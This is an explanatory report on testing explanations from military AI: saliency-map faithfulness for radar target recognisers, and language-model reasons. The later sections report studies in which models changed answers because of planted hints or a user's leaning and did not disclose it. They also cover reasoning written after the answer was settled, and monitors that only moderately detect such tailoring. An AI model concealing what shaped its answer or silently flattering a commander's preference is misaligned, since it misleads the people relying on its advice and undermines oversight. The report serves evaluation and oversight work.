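Those calculations depend on knowing which vehicles were hostile, and nobody may know this if the labels come from earlier strikes. Suppose a force has struck 100 vehicles, 40 of them harmless, and recorded all 100 as hostile. A model that reproduces all those decisions will score 100% on these records but be wrong about 40 vehicles. Its explanations could faithfully show the cues that led to the earlier strikes, including the mistaken ones, and an analyst might take the match with past cases as confirmation.

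The records of the Vincennes show how such a label can arise. The regional command's early report confirmed the "kill" of an Iranian F-14. More than nine hours after the launch, a message from the ship still described the aircraft as an F-14 descending at 7,800 feet. The mistake was bound to be discovered because an airliner was overdue at Dubai. After a strike on an unknown van, there may be no similar report to reveal a mistake. A training record should therefore state how each label was established, and distinguish "weapons found by a ground team" from "struck, never checked".

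## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model relied on. A faithful explanation can expose a bad model, including one that has learned to repeat mistaken strikes, while an unfaithful one can hide the problem. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) measures it by comparing heat maps with maps of human attention. People can easily confuse the two. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns of confirmation bias, in which people see the expected object highlighted and conclude that the network used it.

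### A heat map that looks right

Suppose a supplier's software highlights a disc in the middle of every image without using the network. The vehicles in MSTAR images are centred, so the disc would cover the vehicle every time, and an analyst would probably find the explanation convincing. But if the network were the ConvNeXt-Tiny that Weijie Li and colleagues examined, about half of the evidence would have come from the ground and only 27% from the vehicle.

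A faithful map can also look wrong. Shaya cites a study by Heiligers and Huizing in which Grad-CAM maps showed a radar network relying on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types, although the network was 97.6% accurate. An analyst might have dismissed those maps as faulty, but they fit the other evidence about MSTAR.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine an object's category from those that influence the model. A radar expert can say that a turret is good evidence of a tank, but testing an explanation's faithfulness to the model requires knowing whether the network used the turret. Nobody has a list of the features a real network uses, so the available tests are indirect.

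One of them is infidelity. Software makes random changes I to the image x, uses the attributions φ to predict how much the score f will fall each time, and averages the squared errors:

infidelity = average of (Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

A lower number is better. Hu and colleagues report this measure for MSTAR alongside the subjective ratings of their heat maps:

| Method | Rating out of 10 | Infidelity |
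|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.00 | 0.0000035 |
| Gradients | 2.15 | 0.0423 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.90 | 0.0697 |
| SHAP | 5.70 | 0.0009 |
| Their variant of SHAP | 5.95 | 0.000071 |

Hu and colleagues tested seven methods, and the one rated worst has the lowest infidelity. They write that their own variant did best, but in their table its infidelity is 20 times that of Grad-CAM. Across the seven methods, the rank correlation between rating and infidelity is 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

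This doesn't establish that Grad-CAM is the most faithful method. Infidelity depends on how large the random changes are and how the software scales the maps, and Hu and colleagues specify neither. If the changes barely affect the score, an almost blank map predicts their effect very well. The table is better evidence that a rating cannot replace a measurement.

### Randomising the weights

A saliency map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one cannot explain anything the trained network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced a network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back, and recomputed the map at each stage. Second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with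 those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed when the network's weights changed. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a trained network.

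The test result can depend on how the tester compares the maps. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. But the rank correlation with the original map, counting positive and negative values separately, fell to zero almost immediately. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a correlation close to zero once the last layer was random. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the pixel values, so the picture stays visible in the map whatever the weights are. A tank's bright points would probably stay visible too, so a map from a random network could still look like a tank.

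The result also depends on the images used. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and the task determined which one mattered. MSTAR is probably a poor choice for this test because each image has one vehicle in the middle. Even a method that passes may highlight the wrong things, since the test only checks whether its maps change with the weights.

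### Deleting and inserting regions

In a deletion test, software hides the region that the explanation ranks highest, then the next, and records the model's score after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly and leave a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the regions in the same order, so a faithful ranking should produce a large area. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) applies both tests to explanations of breast scans.

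The model gives the invented radar image a score of 10 for "T-72". The score falls to 4 with the vehicle hidden, 3 with only the ground visible, 1 with only the shadow visible, and 0 with everything hidden. Map A ranks the vehicle first, then the ground, then the shadow. Map B, which an analyst would probably prefer, puts the shadow ahead of the ground.

| Map and fill | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Average height of curve |
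|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, neutral fill | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3.3 |
| B, neutral fill | 10 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4.0 |
| A, black fill | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| B, black fill | 10 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5.2 |

Map A does better with a neutral fill. The lower two rows use zeros instead, as many image tools do. Zeros look like shadow in a radar image, so hiding the shadow changes almost nothing, while hiding the ground makes it look like one huge shadow. If the network gives that image 5 points for "T-72", map B does better, even though neither the network nor the maps have changed.

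The 5 points are invented, but real networks have this problem. In *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025), a network given images made entirely of fill still confidently named a category for most fills. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* found that neither faint noise nor zeros gave a score of zero for every vehicle type, which is one reason it reports results as shares instead of points. A black patch can also distort the brightness scaling of the whole image, so Shaya calculated the scaling from only the visible pixels.

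Picard and colleagues used deletion to rank more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking changed depending on how the deleted pixels were filled. In theory, the same happens with a model that only adds up weighted pixels. Integrated gradients is among the best possible methods when the pixels are set to zero, but the plain gradient map is among the best when random noise is added to them. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from images very unlike the network's training data. None of the usual fills both removed the information and kept the image realistic.

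An unfamiliar image can even raise a score that should fall. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025), covering part of a field in an overhead photograph with a black rectangle raised the network's score for "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99.

Duplicate evidence causes a different error. If either of two features is enough for the label, removing one changes nothing, so the test wrongly scores it as useless. This may often happen with MSTAR, because a network trained on it can usually find the label from the vehicle or the ground alone. A map that highlights only the vehicle would do well on sufficiency, which measures how much of the network's score remains when only the highlighted part is kept, but badly on comprehensiveness, which measures how much the score falls when that part is removed.

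Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that testers must justify their choice of measure by what the explanation is for. An officer who wants to know whether the model would give the same label on different terrain needs a test that changes the terrain, and sufficiency alone could falsely reassure the officer.

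Training can reduce the problem of unfamiliar images. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if the model's training covered the kind of altered input used in the test. A supplier could train a recogniser on images with random patches hidden, provided it delivers the model trained this way.

### Planting a false cue

Researchers can test an explanation against a known correct answer by building that answer into the training data. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) shuffled the two labels on photographs of easily confused bird species, so that the bird in a photograph no longer predicted its label. They then altered every image that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark. A network that does well on such data must be using the alteration.

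Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. When the altered area covered 40% of the image, SHAP, the best of five methods, put an average of 69% of its attribution there. A random map would have put 40% there, and a perfect map 100%. The methods often detected a watermark more easily than its absence, which is worrying for radar, where a missing barrel may be the reason for a label.

False alarms, where an explanation highlights a feature the model ignores, are just as serious. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background in X-rays and photographs of dogs. They scored each attribution map by its similarity to the correct one, where 1 means identical. On the dog photographs, gradient maps scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76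 for networks that ignored it, so an analyst would have seen the tag highlighted either way. No attribution method reliably exposed the blur.

The same study asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model for use. No type of explanation led them to reject the faulty models conclusively unless they knew what cue to look for, and even then only a method that tests for named concepts did.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, finding that explanations contain a significant amount of information about unknown planted cues. Both findings can be right, because a statistical comparison of many maps may detect a pattern that a person looking at a few would miss. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) traced predictions to particular regions of particular training images and found planted patches that ordinary attribution had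 missed. An investigator could use this approach to ask whether a "T-72" label came from the turret or the grass in the training images.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on models with known cues before anyone explains the real one. For radar, a tester could shuffle the labels of the T-62 and T-72 images, then brighten the ground by 3 decibels in every image now labelled "T-72". This would imitate the brightness differences that Li and colleagues found in MSTAR, and would be about as hard to see as the blur. The shuffling is essential because it stops the vehicle alone from predicting the label. In an earlier test with dogs and birds, Zhou and colleagues found that a network could do well from either the animal or the background alone, so nobody could say which map was correct. Even with shuffling, the radar network might compare the ground with the vehicle, which would make some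 attribution to the vehicle legitimate. A method that finds one planted cue may also fail to find a different one.

### Comparing methods on one image

An analyst without time for experiments might run several explanation methods on the same image to see whether they agree, but they often don't. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a survey by Krishna and colleagues in which 84% of practitioners had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction, with no standard way to resolve them.

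Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Integrated gradients and Shapley's rule, for example, can divide the same score differently and both be defensible. Methods that share a flaw can also agree on a wrong explanation. LIME and SHAP both hide parts of the image, so a bad fill for those parts can mislead both in the same way. Agreement counts for much less when the sources are not independent, as with the Patriot batteries' matching reports of a missile. Comparing methods is most useful for finding explanations that need further testing. If one map highlights the turret and another the field, the analyst should hide each in turn and check the score.

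### Small changes to the image

If a tiny change to an image leaves the network's output almost the same, the explanation should stay almost the same too. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) tested this in a benchmark of 13 methods on eight networks. The test altered each of 1,000 photographs slightly, three times, and measured the largest change in the explanation map. For Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, the average was 0.189 on ResNet-50, a conventional image network, and 17.176 on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that compares all parts of an image with one another. A few extreme images inflate the second figure, so the typical difference is smaller.

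A map that never changed would get a perfect score on this test without explaining anything. Attention rollout was the steadiest method on ViT-B/16, with an average of 0.090, but its brightest pixel fell within the box around the object only 64% of the time. A random pixel would have done so about 61% of the time.

The change has to be one the sensor could produce. Klotz and colleagues point out that speckle, which pervades radar images, multiplies the brightness, whereas the noise in multispectral optical images is typically independent of the brightness and added to it. Shifting the image by one pixel is a safer test than turning the vehicle by a degree, because the echo from a flat edge can fade within a few degrees, and a faithful map should then change.

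### What the benchmarks have found

Nishankar and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison across types of network, and mainly found that results don't transfer well between them. They ranked the methods on each network by how often the brightest pixel fell within the box around the object. The average rank correlation between networks was 0.35, and only 0.17 between the conventional network and one of the newest designs. A supplier therefore can't justify using Grad-CAM on a new transformer by citing its success on older networks. SARATR-X, the radar foundation model that Shaya tested, is a type of transformer.

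The box test also overstates how well the methods perform. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three of the networks, but those scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.60 when the test measured how much of the whole map lay within the object's exact outline. No method exceeded 0.60 on any network by this measure. Even a perfect score would show only that the highlight falls on the object. If a network uses the background, an accurate map should highlight areas outside the object.

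Other benchmarks have examined the tests themselves. In *DocXEval* (2026), which covers models that read documents, two of the faithfulness measures did not correlate with the rest. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) found that changing the threshold at which a pixel counts as highlighted can reverse the ranking of methods.

Klotz and colleagues studied a problem closer to the military one, testing ten measures of explanation quality on five explanation methods and three sets of optical satellite images. Measures based on randomisation and small changes were more reliable than those based on deletion. They also cite a review of about 200 studies of overhead imagery, only 16 of which measured the quality of explanations. None of these benchmarks uses radar images, so their rankings are a poor basis for choosing a method for a radar recogniser.

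### What a test authority could require

There is no published pass mark for when an explanation is faithful enough for targeting, but an authority can require the supplier's method to beat worthless ones, such as highlighting a disc in the centre of every image or ranking the image regions at random. The test images should include off-centre vehicles, because the disc will score misleadingly well if every vehicle is in the centre.

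Before accepting the explanations, the authority could reasonably ask for these results on the delivered system:

1. The maps change when testers randomise the weights, measured by a number as well as by eye.
2. The method beats the disc and the random ordering in deletion tests with at least two fills, such as radar noise and real clutter from another image. Black can be a third, but not the only one.
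3. In a dry run on the same type of network, the method finds planted cues that the supplier didn't know about in advance. The supplier also reports how often it highlights those cues when the network ignores them.
4. The maps stay much the same under realistic speckle and one-pixel shifts that leave the score almost unchanged.
5. The accuracy figures come with results for the vehicle alone and the background alone, as Shaya recommends.

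The authority should fix the fills, thresholds and measures before it sees any results, because a supplier could otherwise pick the combination that favours its method. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading, so the authority should run the tests itself. If the attributions add up to the model's score, the authority should not accept this as proof that the explanation matches the model, since *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to add up pass this check trivially.

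Most of this testing is practical for a recogniser the size of Shaya's, which trains quickly on MSTAR. Randomising the weights requires access to them, and the dry run requires training extra networks. For a large commercial model behind a supplier's interface, the authority could run only the deletion and stability tests unless the contract gave it more access. It would also have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier replaced the network, because each result applies only to one method on one model.

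A recogniser that fails these tests might still be accurate enough to use. The authority could then accept it and have the supplier remove the heat map from the display, since a convincing heat map that does not match the model is probably worse than none.

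## Reasons given by language models

A radar recogniser produces only scores, so a separate method has to compute the reasons for them. A language model, like the one American forces have used with Maven, can write reasons for its own output. Staff can have it summarise intelligence reports or rank plans, then ask it to explain the result, and they will get a fluent reply. But that explanation is another output of the same network, and it can be wrong even when the summary or ranking is right.

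A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network takes in all the text so far, calculates a raw number for every token in its vocabulary, and turns these numbers into scores with the same softmax formula that a classifier uses. The software picks one of the high-scoring tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents, then adjust it so that people or automatic graders rate its answers highly. Neither stage normally checks whether the model's stated reasons match the calculations behind its answers, so training favours plausible reasons whether or not they are faithful.

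### What an officer may see

Suppose a model has read forty reports about a warehouse and answered that it is probably an ammunition store. The officer might see any of these beside the answer:

- **A justification**, written after the answer: "Trucks arrive only at night, and there are armed guards."
- **Reasoning text**, also called a chain of thought, written before the answer. It may run to several pages.
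- **Source links**, which lead to the reports the answer cites.

A language model generates each token based only on the text before it, so a justification written after an answer cannot have influenced that answer. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, but does not always do so. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on "reasoning theater", in which measurements inside the network showed that a model had settled on its answer early and then continued writing.

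Models can also do useful calculation that does not appear in their text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested models with filler tokens, which are meaningless text such as a row of dots. With filler, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic problems rose from 61.7% to 91.7%, although the filler contained no arithmetic. The effect varies a great deal. GPT-5.2 gained 3 points on the same problems and lost 2 on multiplication. The figures for both models may be somewhat biased, because the researchers could not set the opening words of the models' replies.

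Many officers would not see the reasoning text, because the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models show outside users only a summary of it, which is itself another output.

### Hints that change the answer

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether a model's reasoning text reveals what drove its answer. Researchers gave the model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint pointing to one of the options. If the model switched to that option, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that it was mentioned in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not necessarily complete. When further training led models to use such hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

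Young repeated the test on 12 newer and older models from nine developers, not including Anthropic or Google. The 498 exam questions came with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer, and the hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Another model then judged whether the reasoning text showed that the answer depended on the hint:

| Source of the hint | Share of reasoning texts that disclosed it |
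|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% |

The top two rows are the most relevant to a headquarters. Staff may ask a model to reassess a building it assessed the day before, or mention in their request what the general thinks. The new assessment could then repeat the earlier assessment or the general's opinion while appearing to confirm it independently.

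The average disclosure rate was 69.7%, but individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not reliably disclose more. The rates also depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, the model had changed or the judge was more lenient. A second scoring method, which counted any text containing certain key phrases as disclosure, put disclosure of the expert's opinion at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Much of that gap presumably comes from texts that mention the expert and then present the answer as independently reasoned.

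An officer who reads only the final answer would learn much less than one who also reads the reasoning. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero.

Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions at rates of up to 13%, though only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote reasoning text first. For *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues built software to find features that shift a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasons. Across seven models and decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions, they found effects of gender, race and the formality of an applicant's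 writing. A model that summarises intelligence might similarly give more weight to a polished report than to a clumsy translation of a better one.

### A preference buried in the files

In an intelligence summary, a hint is more likely to come from the files than from the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied hints from both sources in 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with up to 1.6 trillion weights. Each of the 5,000 cases asked for a view on a matter such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included evidence of the user's own leaning, for example liberal or conservative. This evidence was either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had apparently fetched. Some cases summarised the leaning plainly, while in others the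 model had to infer it from raw material such as emails and browsing history.

When the evidence came from a tool, the reasoning text of all 15 models was less likely to record a decision to suit the user, by 8 to 77 percentage points. It also recorded such decisions less often for raw material than for summaries, even among cases that the models had rated as equally clear.

The number that matters most for oversight is how often an answer follows the preference without disclosure:

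silent share = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that disclose it)

If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those disclose it, the share that follow it without disclosing it is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. On every model, this share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for fetched material. Some of these answers may match the preference by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced that problem by counting only cases where the model took no firm side when it had no evidence of a preference.

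One possible remedy is to instruct the model to name the source of everything that shaped its answer. This narrowed the gap in disclosure between user messages and fetched material on seven models but widened it on four. On the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because disclosure of preferences in the user's message got worse. Warning the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning made little difference.

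Having a second model read the transcripts was only moderately effective at detecting tailoring. GPT-5.6-Luna scored each transcript for signs of it. Given one tailored transcript and one untailored, it would rank them correctly 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving it the reasoning text as well as the answer improved this by 1 or 2 points when the preference was in the user's message, but made no detectable improvement when the preference came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly from the reasoning text in both cases.

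None of these experiments used intelligence reports or operational plans, but the same problem could easily arise with them. Suppose a planning model can search a headquarters' email, and one message shows that the commander favours the northern route. The model may rank that route first because of the message but give reasons that concern only roads and bridges. The commander would then mistake the ranking for independent support. Staff can check for this by running the request several times without the message, and several times with a version that favours the southern route. If the ranking changes with the message, they know that the message affected it, whatever reasons the model gave.

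There are good arguments against drawing strong conclusions from the hint experiments. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) maintains that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A text might list several real steps but omit one influence. Young also cites work by Baker and colleagues, who argue that incomplete reasoning text can still be very useful for spotting dangerous behaviour. In its 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes the model's written reasoning as "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". That is encouraging for anyone supervising an AI agent, who mainly needs warning of what it will do next. A commander choosing between plans needs to know what influenced the model's advice, and the text may omit the influence of the commander's own opinion.

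### Links to documents

A language model might say of a warehouse, "I judged it an ammunition store because report 12 describes armed guards." This explanation contains two claims. The first is that report 12 describes armed guards, which an officer can check by reading the report. The second is that this description led the model to its answer, which the officer cannot check by reading because it concerns the network's calculations. If the first claim is true and the report is reliable, the guards are evidence about the warehouse even if the second claim is false. The duty to verify a target concerns the warehouse, so a source that staff can check is more useful to them than the model's account of how it reached its answer.

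The links in a language model's answer usually come from a retrieval system, which searches a collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer that cites them. The search may miss a relevant report, or the answer may misstate what a report contains. A link can also lead to a real passage that doesn't support the sentence beside it.

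A unit can measure how well links support the claims in a sample of its own summaries. Suppose a summary makes 20 claims, 16 of them have a link, and 12 of those links lead to a passage that supports the claim. The links are 75% accurate, but they support only 60% of the claims. The second figure is easy to overlook because a reader who checks only the links won't examine the four claims without one. Rates from public web search would be a poor substitute because intelligence files contain code names, contradictory sightings and several reports of the same event.

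Claims without links deserve particular suspicion. They may come from the model's training data, which suppliers seldom disclose, or the model may have made them up. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which leading models made up facts in 27% to 85% of their answers to short factual questions. They invented answers up to 94% of the time when asked about things that do not exist. Those were older models answering without retrieval, which should reduce such errors, but an officer asking about a militia that exists only in a rumour would be asking a similar kind of question.

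A link can be accurate and still lead to a bad source. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), sources with specious numbers influenced four models about as much as sources with sound ones. The models were much better at discounting a source whose described method made no sense. Turning the reasoning text on or off did not change how poorly they judged numbers. An informant's report that "83% of deliveries contain rockets" could therefore sway a summary. The link would correctly lead to that sentence, but the officer would still have to ask how anyone could have arrived at the figure.

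Links also don't show what the model ignored. Every link may be accurate even if the model never mentions report 31, which describes the warehouse as a flour store. Staff can look for such gaps with a version of the deletion test used on images, removing one report at a time and running the question again. For forty reports, this takes forty runs, or a few hundred if they repeat each one to allow for random variation. If the conclusion changes only when report 12 is missing, staff know that it depends on that report without trusting the model's own account. Two reports from the same informant can hide each other's influence, so staff should remove those together.

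### Reading the model's neurons

Interpretability researchers instead study the network's activations, the numbers its units (also called neurons) produce as it processes text. If researchers could follow the activations from report 12 to the word "ammunition", they would have a reason that did not depend on what the model wrote about itself.

For years, most researchers thought individual neurons were the wrong place to start, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to convert the first network's activations into a longer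 list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature was supposed to have a single meaning. But the second network only approximates the first, and Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations for the same reason.

Findings from 2026 suggest that the second network may be unnecessary. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that descriptions based on neurons could be as compact as those based on sparse autoencoders. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further and argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the original evidence for superposition. The essay counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as "neuron poles". It estimates that in one open language model about 90% of these poles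 have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

Some neurons that seemed to mix unrelated jobs had developed one job from another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

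Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how well short written descriptions of neurons matched the text that activated them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

Anthropic published similar results in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it made the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

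This is real progress, but it is a long way from explaining one recommendation to an officer. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off all but the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations with little harm to the model's predictions. That leaves 320 neurons per layer for each token, as inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. If the forty reports on the warehouse come to 50,000 tokens, 16 million activations remain in every layer. Even if each had a clear description, somebody would still have to work out how they combined. Larger models make this harder. In one family, the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Shone and Dunlap add that making a model get even a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

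The investigator also needs access to the network. These studies used open models, and testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished designs. Clear results can also be wrong. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many of these methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

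Neurons are more likely to help the people who test a model before officers use it. A second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that comparing a model's neurons before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into it. A defence ministry could make the same comparison for a model that a contractor had fine-tuned on military documents. Neurons were generally better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose.

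### Compared with older classifiers

Language models have clear advantages over a recogniser with a heat map. Any officer can read "armed guards, report 12, 3 May" and decide whether it matters, whereas few can interpret three highlighted dots in a radar image. The model can also list the evidence against its conclusion and the assumptions behind it, as the Navy's display did after the Vincennes disaster. An officer can ask it which reports disagree or what would change the answer. The reasoning text can also be useful, since in Young's best case it disclosed the hint nine times in ten.

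The fluency of these explanations is also an argument against them. An analyst can tell from a scattered heat map that something is wrong, but a language model's prose may read just as smoothly when the evidence is thin. If the analyst asks the model whether the commander's email affected the ranking, the answer is another output, and a denial does not prove that the email had no effect. Kane and Chaudhry fear that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates will encourage operators to defer to the model too much. Disclosure rates may also change with each new model fielded under the Pentagon's 30-day target. In Young's test, the rates for two DeepSeek models differed by 15 points.

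Language models are better than classifiers at presenting evidence, but there is little evidence that their accounts of their own reasoning can be trusted. A display could therefore put claims with checked links first, mark unsupported claims, and label the reasoning text as the model's own account. A supplier can remove a misleading heat map without changing the classification, but a language model's persuasive wording is part of its answer, so somebody has to check the claims before the answer reaches the commander.

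## Whether explanations improve the decision

An explanation could make staff more or less alert to claims that need checking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when the machine has proved reliable. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both, by following the machine when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The largest attempt to find out whether explanations help people do this was DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021.

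### What DARPA set out to build

DARPA began planning its explainable AI programme in 2015. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) outlined the programme for prospective bidders and included the psychology of explanation alongside the models and the interface. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes the intended users as people who depend on a system's recommendations or actions, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which alerts to pursue. DARPA wanted these users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Explanations therefore had to help users predict when the system would fail, as well as justify individual answers.

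DARPA backed three technical strategies. "Deep explanation" meant changing a deep network so that it learned features people could understand, or training a second network to describe the first. "Interpretable models" meant using more structured methods, such as lists of if-then rules with probabilities attached. "Model induction" meant experimenting on a black box and fitting a simpler model to the results, as LIME does.

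Eleven teams developed the systems: five worked on intelligence analysis, three on autonomous systems and three on both. In the analysis problem, software searches a large collection of video, images and text for events of interest, such as two trucks loading cargo. Such software often raises false alarms, and an analyst decides which results to report. In the autonomy problem, an operator sends a drone or robot on a mission, reviews an account of what it did, and decides which tasks to give it next time.

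The teams worked mostly with civilian material, including cooking videos, film clips and the strategy game StarCraft II. Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts, so that its system could give two wheels and handlebars as the reason for labelling an object a bicycle. Charles River Analytics added and removed concepts in a network, measured the effect on the output and presented the result as a short narrative. The Palo Alto Research Center came closer to a military task with a simulated drone. Its software divided the drone's flight path into segments and could explain them one at a time.

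A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

### How DARPA tested the explanations

The psychology team described a chain of effects. A good explanation satisfies the user and improves the user's mental model, which is the user's own picture of how the system works. A better mental model leads to better decisions, and replaces blanket trust or mistrust with a sense of when to rely on the system. The chain can break at any point, so the evaluators wanted a separate measurement for each part:

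| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How clear and useful the user finds the explanation |
| Mental model | Whether the user can predict what the system will do in a new situation |
| Task performance | Whether the user's decisions are better |
| Trust | Whether the user knows when to rely on the system and when not to |

Each experiment was to compare four conditions. Some participants would use the new system with its explanations switched off, some with full explanations, and some with only part of each explanation. A control group would use a leading system that could not produce explanations. Comparing full explanations with none measures their effect, since the underlying model is the same. The partial explanations show which components matter. Comparing the new system with the control shows whether the developers gave up accuracy to make it explainable.

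### What the teams found

About 12,700 people took part. Researchers guided some 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the other 10,800 worked alone, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, who took over the programme from Gunning in 2019, lists the main lessons:

- Users preferred systems that explained their decisions.
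- Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for users to need the help.
- They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse.
- Measurements could change over time, so a single session may give a misleading result.
- Trust rose well beyond the level that explanations produced when users could also give the system advice.

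Turek does not say how large any of these effects were and refers to a May 2019 report on the first phase, so it is unclear how much the later experiments contributed to the list.

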